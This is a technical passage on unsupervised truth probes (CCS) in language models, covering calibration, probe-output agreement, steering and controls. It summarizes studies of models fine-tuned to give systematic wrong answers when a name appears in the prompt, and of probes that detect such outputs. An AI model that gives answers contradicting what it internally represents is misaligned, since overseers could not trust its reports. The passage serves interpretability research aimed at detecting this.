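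A loss encourages calibration if it is lowest, on average, when the output probability equals the true frequency. Squared error does this. If "Yes" is right for 70% of a group of similar questions, the expected squared error of the output $p$ is $0.7(1-p)^2 + 0.3p^2$, which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. The CCS loss doesn't use the right answers. For a consistent pair with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, only its confidence term remains, $\min\{p, 1-p\}^2$, which is 0.09 at $p = 0.7$ and 0.0001 at $p = 0.99$. This term therefore pushes the probe towards near-certainty even on questions where it is right only half the time.

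The limited flexibility of a linear probe and any penalty on large weights limit how extreme the probabilities get. For *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger trained CCS with a mild weight penalty. Removing it made the loss on test pairs much worse and lowered accuracy somewhat.

### Pairs with incoherent probabilities

The loss on held-out pairs gives some information about the probabilities and requires no labels. Some of Roger's trained CCS probes had a loss on such pairs above 0.2, which is the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for every text.

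For example, suppose the probe gives 0.95 to the "Yes" text of a pair and 0.90 to the "No" text. The loss is $0.85^2 + 0.90^2 \approx 1.53$, over seven times that of the constant probe. But the averaged probability of "Yes" is $\tfrac12(0.95 + 1 - 0.90) = 0.525$, so the probe answers "Yes". If "Yes" is correct, the pair counts as a success, even though the probe gave the false text a probability of 0.90.

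The average of 0.525 comes from two confident but contradictory judgments, rather than from uncertainty. The histogram of "Yes" probabilities in the original CCS paper shows only training pairs. Roger plotted the same histogram with test pairs and found a group of these contradictory pairs around 0.5. The probe usually still favoured the right answer on these pairs, so its answers near 0.5 could be right much more than half the time. Its answers near 0 and 1 are right less often than those probabilities imply.

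An investigator can detect this by reporting the average of $|p(x^+) + p(x^-) - 1|$ on held-out pairs, which also needs no labels. The absolute difference is 0.85 for the pair above and zero for a pair at 0.525 and 0.475, although both pairs have the same averaged probability.

### What recalibration changes

Recalibration adjusts the probabilities after training, and it does need labels. Temperature scaling divides the probe's score by a positive number $\tau$ before applying the sigmoid:

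$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\tilde\phi(x) + b}{\tau}\right).$$

With $\tau = 3.3$, for example, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.80. Platt scaling also adjusts the offset. These methods estimate only one or two numbers, so they need far fewer labels than a supervised probe. But the labelled questions must resemble the ones of interest. Labels for settled facts show how often answers given a probability of 0.9 are correct for such facts. That rate may be quite different for questions that no one can check, which are the main reason for using an unsupervised probe. Burns and colleagues list calibrating CCS's probabilities as future work.

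They also call the model's own answers "calibrated", but in a different sense. If $l_+$ and $l_-$ are the logits of the two answer words, they choose "Yes" when $l_+ > l_- + \gamma$, and set $\gamma$ so that half of the answers are "Yes". This corrects a bias toward one word, and it raised accuracy by about 5% on average. The method needs no labels, but it assumes that half of the correct answers are "Yes", and it doesn't make the probabilities match actual frequencies.

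Recalibration provides no evidence about whether the model uses a direction, because dividing the score by $\tau$ changes only the length of $\theta$. Steering by a fixed distance, ablating the direction or exchanging components along it gives exactly the same result before and after recalibration, even if the ECE has fallen from 0.19 to zero. Moving along a well-calibrated probe's direction can also have little effect. In the earlier two-coordinate example, a suitably scaled noise-cancelling probe would be perfectly calibrated, but a step along its direction would hardly change the sum that the later layers compute.

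### Whether models act on their confidence

Testing whether a model uses a confidence signal requires looking at its behaviour. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied when models decline to answer. They tested four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, on 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and measured the models' confidence in two ways. The first was the probability of the chosen option, after temperature scaling fitted on 1,000 other questions. GPT-4o needed a temperature of 4.1, which means its raw probabilities were far too extreme. The second was verbal confidence, measured in a separate run where the model saw its own answer and chose one of ten categories from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

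Kumaran and colleagues then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, which GPT-4o chose 56.6% of the time. Its scaled probability from the first round predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty, its semantic features or the availability of relevant text, with an effect about ten times as large. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

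Kumaran and colleagues tested whether this relationship was causal by steering Gemma. They selected 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly: 25 where its answer was much more probable than abstaining and 25 where the margin was small. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a steering vector on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, on 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence, and on 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. The method is supervised, because selecting the questions required both the correct answers and Gemma's output probabilities.

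The direction clearly affects abstention, but whether it represents confidence is less clear. The two groups of questions also differed in how probable the abstention option was, so a direction that only promotes that option could have the same effect. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers. However, Gemma abstains whenever the abstention option is the most probable, so this shift is almost a restatement of the outcome.

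Verbal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the scaled probabilities did, yet in all four models it helped predict abstention even after controlling for those probabilities. In Gemma, the activations just before the answer contained information about both measures. The remaining information about correctness in those activations did not help predict abstention (its AUROC was 0.51, where 0.50 is chance). For probing, this means that the signal that best predicts whether an answer is right may not be the one that guides the model's decision to abstain.

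A follow-up study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), steered Gemma 4 31B along the component of the verbal-confidence direction orthogonal to the output-probability direction. Steering toward low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained. Neither study tested unsupervised directions, but their results are a reason not to simply pick the best-calibrated candidate when looking for a direction the model uses.

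### Comparing the probe with the model question by question

The next test is to compare the probe's answers with the model's. With contrast pairs, the probe is usually applied to activations at the answer token. In a model that processes text from left to right, these activations come too late to affect the probability the model gave that token. The probe and the output may agree there because both depend on the same earlier activations, or because the activations at the answer token encode that the model had predicted that answer. To get a hint about whether the model uses the direction, one can apply the probe before the output, for instance at the full stop after "Canada", and compare its answer with the TRUE or FALSE that follows.

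Suppose an investigator does this for 1,000 statements, half of them true, with these results:

| | Model prints TRUE | Model prints FALSE |
|---|---|---|
| Probe classifies as true | 430 | 70 |
| Probe classifies as false | 170 | 330 |

The two agree on 760 statements, or 76%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. The probe classifies 50% of the statements as true and the model labels 60% TRUE, so two unrelated classifiers with these rates would agree on $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 50\%$. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible:

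$$\kappa = \frac{0.76 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.52.$$

If both had classified 90% of the statements as true, chance alone would give 82% agreement, so 76% would be worse than chance.

Kappa still includes agreement that arises because the probe and the model are both often right. If the statements are labeled, one can also look at the errors. Suppose that the probe and the model are both right on 640 of the 760 statements where they agree. Exactly one of them is right on each of the 240 disagreements, and suppose this is the probe on 160 and the model on 80. Their accuracies are then 80% and 72%. The gap of 8 percentage points comes entirely from the disagreements, since $(160 - 80)/1000 = 0.08$.

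If the probe's and the model's errors were independent, both would be wrong on $0.20 \times 0.28 = 5.6\%$ of statements, but here both are wrong on 12%. The probe may be decoding the answer the model is about to give, including its mistakes, or some statements may be hard for any classifier. To separate these explanations, one could compare the probe with the answers of a second model of similar accuracy. If the probe shares as many errors with the second model, the difficulty of the statements may be enough to explain the overlap.

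The model's log-odds $\ell$ provide more detail than its choice of word. Suppose a model has log-odds of $+3$ for every true statement and $+1$ for every false one. It always prints TRUE and is only 50% accurate, but its log-odds separate the two classes perfectly. One can correlate the probe's score with $\ell$, preferably separately for true and false statements. Across all statements, the two would be correlated even if they shared nothing except that both track truth.

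As in a transfer test, the investigator should fix the probe's sign before measuring agreement, because choosing the sign that agrees better with the model guarantees at least 50% agreement.

High agreement hints that the model may rely on the direction, but it also occurs when the probe decodes an answer the model has already computed elsewhere. Low agreement is also ambiguous, because the model may represent the right answer without giving it, or the probe may be following a distractor or noise.

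### When probes are right and outputs are wrong

Burns and colleagues tried to make models give wrong answers by starting their prompts with several incorrectly answered questions. Most models were hardly affected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS and UnifiedQA's answers must therefore have disagreed on at least 12.9% of the questions with the misleading prefix, and CCS must have been right in most of those cases.

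The result above used activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input. With activations from the decoder, which produces the answer from the encoder's activations, the accuracy of CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, much like the accuracy of the output. So the encoder still contained the information, but the direction CCS found in the decoder, closer to the output, gave more of the wrong answers. We would expect this if probes near the output partly decode the answer the model is about to give.

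We can be less sure that the prefix made the model imitate mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the model may have done worse because the prompt was unusual. They also did not intervene on the encoder, so we do not know whether the decoder ignored the direction CCS found or used it along with other information that outweighed it.

How much better a probe does than the output also depends on the questions. *The Confidence Manifold* compared both on TruthfulQA in four models, using AUROC. The probability a model gives when asked whether an answer is true scored 0.44 to 0.64, CCS 0.54 to 0.85, and supervised probes 0.80 to 0.94. On three standard datasets, the same output measure scored 0.93 to 0.95 in Qwen2-7B, about as well as a supervised classifier of its activations. Models often output the misconceptions in TruthfulQA confidently,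 so a large gap there is weak evidence of a large gap on ordinary questions.

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at why probes and outputs disagree. They trained supervised linear probes on the last layer of GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and compared the probes' probabilities with those the models gave to the answers. They also tried a weighted average of the two, choosing the weight on 500 separate examples. The table gives the accuracies, with a dash where the average brought no improvement.

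| Dataset | Model | Output | Probe | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-no questions) | GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | – |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science questions) | GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (factual claims) | GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | – |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements by how confident the probe and the model were. In "confabulation", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. In "heterogeneity", the probe and the model do well on different questions. In "deception", a term they say does not imply intention, the probe is confidently right and the model confidently wrong. Most disagreements occurred where the probe or the model was uncertain. Confident contradictions were rare on BoolQ and SciQ and more common on CREAK, where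 the probe also made more errors. Liu and colleagues used one prompt format per experiment and think a better one could change the CREAK results considerably.

Liu and colleagues conclude that much of the probes' advantage comes from better calibration on uncertain questions, rather than from hidden knowledge that the models' confident answers contradict. Training also matters, because the probes were trained on many labelled examples while the models were only prompted. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs, its answers were 6.9% more accurate than the original model's probe on SciQ and 4.0% more accurate on CREAK, but 1.7% less accurate on BoolQ.

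These explanations don't apply directly to CCS, which is trained without labels and need not be well calibrated. Sorting its disagreements this way would first require recalibrating it. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.95, while CCS gives the right answer 0.99. This looks like a confident contradiction. But if CCS is right on only 60% of the questions to which it gives 0.99, its recalibrated probability is 0.60 and the case counts as confabulation.

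The gain from averaging, particularly on SciQ, implies that the output contains useful information that the probe misses. Liu and colleagues infer that the models encode some of it nonlinearly. In a later causal test, ablating the probe direction may therefore leave much of a model's ability intact even if the model uses that direction.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

When a model answers wrongly, it is often unclear whether it represents the right answer at all. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models to make specific errors. They fine-tuned eight base models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, separately on 12 datasets, which gave 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when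 it contained "Bob". For sums, Bob accepts a result if it equals the true sum with the first digit raised by one. For product reviews, he calls any review positive if it contains a word from a list of positive words. The name determines how the model itself answers, whereas in the film-review experiments the prompt included a character's opinion as a distractor.

In the main test, Mallen and colleagues fitted probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and applied them to the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. They measured the share of a performance gap that each probe recovered:

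$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

The floor is the AUROC, measured against the truth, of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, which averaged 0.53. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on true answers in Alice's contexts, which averaged 0.87. The AUROCs in the table are approximate values derived from these averages.

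| Probe | Fitted on | Gap recovered | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice, easy | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| CCS | Alice, easy | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Top principal component | Alice, easy | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| CCS | All data | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| Top principal component | All data | 0.36 | 0.65 |

Both unsupervised probes recovered about half of the gap without having seen any of Bob's prompts, and they rarely switched to predicting Bob's answers. Their performance on his prompts depended mostly on their performance on Alice's. Supervised probes were less predictable, and in later layers they sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe had at least 95% of its best advantage over chance. Choosing that layer required labels.

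The unsupervised methods did much worse when fitted on all the contexts together, which is how someone who didn't know which contexts to trust would use them. Mallen and colleagues conclude that the methods gain nothing directly from being unsupervised. The methods may have done worse because Bob's answers are as consistent and confident as the truth, so a second property of the mixed data also satisfies the CCS loss. Prompt wording also affected the results. In Mistral 7B, CCS recovered 0.67 of the gap with a single prompt template and −0.01 with a mixture of templates. It recovered 0.52 when the varied texts had a standard frame ending in "Is the statement factually correct?"

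The probe scores also helped to detect when a model was giving Bob's answers. For each question, Mallen and colleagues combined the scores of the probes from all layers and measured how far the result was from the usual pattern on Alice's easy questions. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.90 for CCS, 0.91 for the top principal component and 0.95 for the best supervised probes. The detector did worse on the datasets where the fine-tuned models behaved similarly for Alice and Bob (0.69 for CCS on capital cities, for example), although the names differed there too, which suggests that it wasn't reacting only to the name.

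These results show that the truth is often decodable when the model gives a wrong answer, but not that the model does not use it. To follow Bob's rule for sums, a model might compute the true sum and then change the first digit. In another dataset, Alice answers whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, while Bob's answer depends on the city's longitude, so the model could give Bob's answer without using the latitude. A probe could contradict the output equally often in both cases. Mallen and colleagues also intervened on these models by reflecting activations along probe directions, but they compared only supervised directions.

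### Which patterns call for an intervention

An intervention is best justified when the probe is right on most of its disagreements with the model, remains confident after recalibration, and gives similar answers with different random seeds. If the probe also works at a position before the output, the model could have used the direction but apparently gave a different answer. The investigator should then intervene separately on the questions where the probe and the model agree and on those where they disagree. If the intervention changes $\ell$ only where they agree, the model may use the direction only in some contexts. If it changes $\ell$ in both groups, the model probably responds to the direction throughout but gives more weight to something else on the disagreements.

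An intervention is also needed when agreement is high and the probe and the model share more errors than the difficulty of the questions can explain. Intervening at the earliest layer where the agreement appears is more informative than intervening in the last few layers. In those last layers, a direction that decodes the model's upcoming answer may be close to the one that raises the logit of the word TRUE, so steering would probably work even if the direction represented only the choice of word.

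Other patterns are a reason to work on the probe first. If a feature such as a name or a topic predicts the disagreements, the investigator should return to the distractor checks. If the disagreements change from seed to seed, or occur mainly where the recalibrated probe is close to 0.5, they are probably noise. If there are only 20 disagreements and the probe is right on 14, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time even if the probe and the model were equally accurate, so it would be better to collect more questions before looking for hidden knowledge.

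## Steering along the direction

Steering tests whether moving activations along a direction is enough to change what the model does. The result depends on which vector the investigator adds, where they add it, how large it is and what they measure. A poor choice of any of these can hide a real effect. Most published results concern directions fitted with labels, but Marks and Tegmark also steered with directions found by CCS.

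### Where to push

A good way to find where to steer is to swap whole residual-stream vectors between a true and a false statement, as Marks and Tegmark did before fitting any probe. If replacing the whole vector at some position and layer hardly changes the log-odds, a push of natural size along one direction there is unlikely to change them more. In LLaMA-2-13B, they chose the last token of the statement and the full stop after it rather than the end of the prompt, where the vectors already encode the answer. When they applied the model's final decoding step to those end-of-prompt vectors, the top tokens were words such as "true" and "TRUE". Steering there would therefore show little more than that one can edit the answer.

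A site found using one kind of text may not work for another. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the full stop carried information about the whole statement. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it did so for statements about cities but not for translations of Spanish words. The investigator should therefore repeat the swaps on the texts they plan to steer.

The site also affects which direction an unsupervised probe finds. At the last word of a statement, the top principal components sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether or not they were true. At the full stop, the same analysis separated true statements from false ones.

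### Which vector to add

In his reply to Roger's critique of CCS, Burns suggested steering with the mean difference between the groups that CCS predicts to be true and false, instead of the more obvious choice, the CCS weight vector. The mean difference should often steer better than weights that cancel noise.

In the earlier two-coordinate example, the noise-cancelling score $h_1 - 0.9\,h_2$ classifies about 87% of individual statements correctly. The second coordinate is unrelated to this score, so it has the same average in both predicted groups. The mean difference between the groups therefore points exactly along $(1, 0)$, even though 13% of the pseudo-labels are wrong. A unit step in this direction changes the sum $h_1 + h_2$ by 1, compared with 0.07 for a unit step along the probe's weights.

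There is also a general argument for steering along the mean difference $\Delta\mu$. Suppose that the later layers compute a weighted sum $r^\top h$ that is higher, on average, for true statements than for false ones. Then $r^\top\Delta\mu > 0$, so a step along $\Delta\mu$ must raise the sum, whatever the weights $r$ are. Mallen and colleagues cite a proof by Belrose of this property, and of the stronger result that the mean difference is in a certain sense the best vector to add in the worst case. A step along noise-cancelling weights can lower the sum. For example, $h_1 + 2h_2$ is one unit higher on average for true statements, but a step along $(1, -0.9)$ lowers it.

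Pseudo-labels also have a practical advantage over the raw CCS weights, which apply only to the site where CCS was fitted. Because the labels are attached to statements, an investigator can run CCS at the answer token, where it usually works best, and then compute the mean difference at the full stop or in another layer.

With contrast pairs, the answer word can affect the steering vector. If CCS predicts "Yes" for 60% of the questions, 60% of the texts it predicts to be true are "Yes" texts, compared with 40% of the others. The mean difference between the two groups then includes 0.2 times the difference between "Yes" and "No" texts, which can be large. Subtracting the mean activation for each answer word first, as CCS does, removes this part.

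Useless probes can also produce effective vectors, which is a more serious problem. For example, a probe that scores statements by the second coordinate alone classifies them no better than chance. But high values of the second coordinate tend to occur with high values of the first, so the mean difference between the probe's predicted groups points along $(0.9, 1)$. A unit step in that direction changes $h_1 + h_2$ by 1.41, more than a unit step along the true mean difference does. Steering tests should therefore include control vectors, made by putting random probes through the same procedure as CCS, from pseudo-labels to mean difference.

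Nobody seems to have published an experiment that steers with the mean difference between the groups that CCS predicts. There is some evidence that vectors found without labels can work. In *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) use probability weighting to extract a representation of gender without labelled data, then use it to reduce gender bias in a model's predictions. The method also worked for racial bias. But sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions without labels, did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods by Wu, Arora and colleagues. According to Sadeghi and Becker, the labelled mean difference is a strong baseline on AxBench. They add that Li, Patel and colleagues, whose inference-time intervention adds vectors to the outputs of attention heads, also found that a mean difference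 can steer better than a trained probe.

### How far to push, and what to measure

A natural size for the push is the distance between an average false statement and an average true one, as the probe sees them. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same probe score as the average true statement. For a probe direction $\theta$, the vector is

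$$v = \frac{\theta^\top\Delta\mu}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\,\theta,$$

and its length is $\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert$ times the cosine between $\theta$ and $\Delta\mu$. If the cosine is 0.5, the push is half as long as the one along the mean difference. An investigator without labels can estimate $\Delta\mu$ from the pseudo-labels.

Testing one steering strength isn't enough, because a small push may have no visible effect and a large one may disrupt the model. Testing several strengths in both directions shows whether the effect grows steadily and reverses with the sign. The investigator should also decide in advance which prompts and answer words to use and how large an effect would count, then test the vector on inputs not used to fit it. Marks and Tegmark took vectors from city statements or number comparisons and tested them on Spanish translations. Sadeghi and Becker required a new direction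 to steer at least 10% better than the mean difference, and they counted one test as a failure because the best direction gained only 9.6%.

Marks and Tegmark computed the normalized indirect effect with the difference in probability, $\text{PD} = P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$, in place of the log-odds. For pushes from true to false, it is

$$\text{NIE}_{\text{true}\to\text{false}} = \frac{\text{PD}^+_* - \text{PD}^+}{\text{PD}^- - \text{PD}^+},$$

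where the superscript gives the truth of the statements and the asterisk marks the value after steering. Suppose PD averages $+0.6$ on true statements and $-0.4$ on false ones. If subtracting the vector lowers the average for true statements to $-0.3$, the NIE is $-0.9/-1.0 = 0.9$.

Measuring a vector's effect as a difference in probability, rather than in log-odds, makes weak vectors look weaker and strong ones look stronger. Suppose the log-odds are $+4$ on every true statement and $-4$ on every false one, and the two words share all the probability. A vector that raises the log-odds on false statements to $-2$ closes 25% of the gap between false and true statements in log-odds, but only about 10% of the gap in probability. A vector that raises them to $+2$ closes 75% of the gap in log-odds and about 90% of the gap in probability.

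### CCS and mean differences in Llama 2

In the main experiment, Marks and Tegmark gave the model two solved examples and then a statement such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", followed by "This statement is:". At the sites found by swapping, they added the vector to the residual stream when the statement was false and subtracted it when the statement was true. For CCS, the city data paired statements with their negations, and the number data paired "larger than" statements with "smaller than" statements. Logistic regression and the mean difference used labels. Another dataset, unrelated to truth, contained passages ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely one.

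| Vector fitted on | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
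| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Larger than | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Larger than | Mean difference | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller than | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Larger and smaller than | Mean difference | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Larger and smaller than | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
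| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

CCS directions can affect the output. In the 13B model, the CCS direction fitted on cities and negations closed 31% of the gap for false statements and 73% for true ones. But the labelled mean difference from the same data closed 85% and 97%, and it had a larger effect than CCS in seven of the eight comparisons. The three methods classified the Spanish translations about equally well, so accuracy didn't predict these differences.

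Part of the mean difference's advantage comes from the scaling, which gives it a longer vector. If the output responded only to the component of a push along the mean difference, and in proportion to it, a direction whose cosine with the mean difference is $c$ would have $c^2$ times its effect. One factor of $c$ comes from the shorter vector and the other from the angle. The results for false statements would then imply a cosine of 0.60, and those for true statements a cosine of 0.87. A single vector can't have both, so this account is too simple, but it suggests that length explains only part of the gap. With a cosine of 0.60, equal lengths would raise the CCS effect on false statements from 0.31 to about 0.5, still well below the mean difference's 0.85.

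CCS did better in the 70B model, at 0.55 and 0.96 against 0.81 and 0.95. It is hard to tell from the figures for true statements which method is best, because every vector fitted on truth data had an effect of at least 0.89. Marks and Tegmark did not report a control with random directions, so some of this effect could come from the model's tendency to print FALSE when something disturbs its activations. That tendency can't explain all of the effect, since the vectors fitted on likely and unlikely text scored only 0.46 and 0.27.

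The mean difference between likely and unlikely text moved false statements 70% of the way toward true in the 13B model, although the corresponding probe was a poor classifier of truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because true translations are also much more probable as text than false ones, with a correlation of 0.95 between truth and probability, but they leave the question open. A test on negated statements, where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones, would help separate the effects of truth and probability.

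More accurate probes can steer less well. Adding "smaller than" number comparisons to the training data made the probes more accurate on the Spanish translations, but in the 13B model it reduced the effect of steering false statements along the mean-difference direction from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark could not explain this.

### Comparing directions at equal side effects

Vectors of equal length can still disturb a model by different amounts. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared directions at an equal side effect on neutral text. They measured the model's next-token probabilities after 200 sentences from Wikipedia, with and without steering, and averaged the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them,

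$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\sum_t p_0(t\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_0(t\mid x)}{p_T(t\mid x)},$$

where $N$ is the set of sentences, $t$ runs over the vocabulary, and $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the probabilities without and with steering. They fixed $K$ at between 0.0013 and 0.0028, depending on the model and concept. In a choice between two words, a shift from 30% to 33% has a divergence of about 0.002, so this is a gentle push.

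They steered at six strengths, which in two of the models ranged from 2% to 80% of the activation's length. Since $K$ grows roughly with the square of the strength, they estimated the effect at the chosen $K$ by interpolating in $\sqrt K$. Suppose a vector has an effect of 0.2 at $K = 0.0009$ and 0.5 at $K = 0.0036$. At $K = 0.0016$, $\sqrt K$ is 0.04, which is a third of the way from 0.03 to 0.06, so the estimated effect is $0.2 + \tfrac13 \times 0.3 = 0.3$.

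Instead of comparing just a probe and a mean difference, they tested a series of directions between the two,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

Small values of $\lambda$ give noise-cancelling directions, and large ones approach the mean difference. $\lambda$ is expressed as a multiple of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per coordinate. All the directions were computed using labels. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Truthfulness was measured as the log-likelihood of the true answer to a TruthfulQA question minus that of the best false answer. Sentiment was measured as the log-odds of positive against negative words after part of a restaurant or shop review.

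Classification worked best near $\lambda = \tau$, where AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference, at $\lambda = 10\tau$ to $316\tau$. For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect. For sentiment, the best probe had 99% to 111% of the mean difference's effect.

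The sentiment result depended on the texts used. The probe used the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the phrase "Overall, the experience was". Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test with matching texts. The table gives the direction's effect at $\lambda = \tau$ as a share of the mean difference's effect.

| Concept | Model | Original texts | Matching texts |
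|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 |

With matching texts, the noise-cancelling direction was a poor choice for sentiment too. Gemma's result for truthfulness is an exception because the mean difference lost more of its effect when the prompt changed. Removing an instruction from the prompt reduced the effect of the mean difference from 0.56 to 0.19, and that of the noise-cancelling direction from about 0.36 to 0.25. An investigator should therefore fit the vector on the same kind of prompt that they will steer, preferably at the same token.

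The broader finding, that the best directions for steering lie closer to the mean difference than the best ones for classification, held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. It also held in the four cases where Sadeghi and Becker could test it by rotating activations toward the direction instead of adding a vector. It is less certain that an intermediate direction can steer better than the mean difference. For sentiment, the intermediate direction that did best on half of the test data steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference on the other half, but with matching texts this gain remained only in Qwen.

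A simple calculation explains much of the pattern. If only the part of a push along the mean difference matters, the effect of $w_\lambda$ relative to the mean difference at the same $K$ is

$$\frac{S(\lambda)}{S(\Delta\mu)} \approx \frac{a_\lambda}{a_{\Delta\mu}}\cos(w_\lambda, \Delta\mu),$$

where $a$ is the strength at which each direction reaches the chosen side effect. Directions at the noise-cancelling end had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the model tolerated pushes along them that were just 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. For truthfulness in Llama at $\lambda = \tau$, the predicted ratio was 0.38 and the measured one was 0.21. Across all 14 directions, the predicted and measured curves had correlations of at least 0.91 in every case.

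The formula could be useful for CCS, although nobody appears to have tried this. An investigator needs no labels to compute the cosine between the CCS weights and the mean difference of its predicted groups, or to find both strengths on neutral text. If the weights steer only as well as the formula predicts, they add nothing to the mean difference, but if they steer better, another part of the weight vector also matters. In Gemma, steering was consistently stronger than the formula predicted, and the mean difference contained a large component that helped neither classification nor steering. An investigator can also compute intermediate directions from pseudo-labels, and these may avoid such a component.

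### Controls

Steering can change behaviour simply by disturbing the model, so the investigator needs to test other directions too. *The Confidence Manifold* steered with the weights of a logistic regression trained on TruthfulQA. In Qwen2-7B, adding the unit-length weight vector at every token during generation lowered the error rate on 617 held-out questions from 56% to 52% at a strength of $+5$ and raised it to 61% at $-5$. The error rates at the two strengths differed by 9.1 percentage points; with random directions, the difference was $-0.8$ points.

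Steering with both signs lets us separate the effect of the direction from general damage. The part of the effect that reverses with the sign is half the difference between the error rates at the two ends, $(61 - 52)/2 = 4.5$ points. The average of the two rates is 56.5%, only half a point above the rate without steering, so general damage was small. If the error rate had risen to 60% at both ends, steering would have damaged the model without moving it toward or away from the truth.

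The study's second control was the same random direction with its component along the probe direction removed. In a space of thousands of dimensions this component is tiny, so the two controls were almost the same vector, and the second adds little information. Across six models, the effect of the probe direction ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points, and its advantage over the second control ranged from 4.1 to 9.6. In the model with the smallest effect, the second control must therefore have moved the error rate at least 1.3 points the other way. With effects this small, the probe direction should be compared with many random directions. If it beats all of 19 random directions, another random direction in its place would have had a 1 in 20 chance of doing the same.

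Random vectors of the same length are a weak control when the model responds less to them than to the direction being tested. For small pushes, $K$ is about half the square of what Shafran and Geva call capacity. In their experiments, capacity was 90% higher for mean differences than for random directions, so a random vector would need to be nearly twice as long to produce the same $K$. The investigator should report comparisons at equal length and at equal $K$.

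Sadeghi and Becker show why a control at equal $K$ matters. They asked models 4,000 factual questions and steered them toward answering "I don't know". On wrong answers that varied when the models were sampled again, steering along the mean difference raised abstentions by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, while random directions raised them by 7, 9 and 1 points. On answers that the models repeated consistently, the mean difference raised abstentions by only 2 to 5 points. Uncertain answers seem to change under almost any steering, so a test on uncertain questions alone would overstate the direction's effect.

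The same experiment included questions that a model had first answered wrongly but answered correctly in at least one further sample. Steering with the vector corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these errors in the three models, while random directions corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. These percentages are imprecise because each group had at most 71 questions, but they provide no evidence that the vector retrieved facts.

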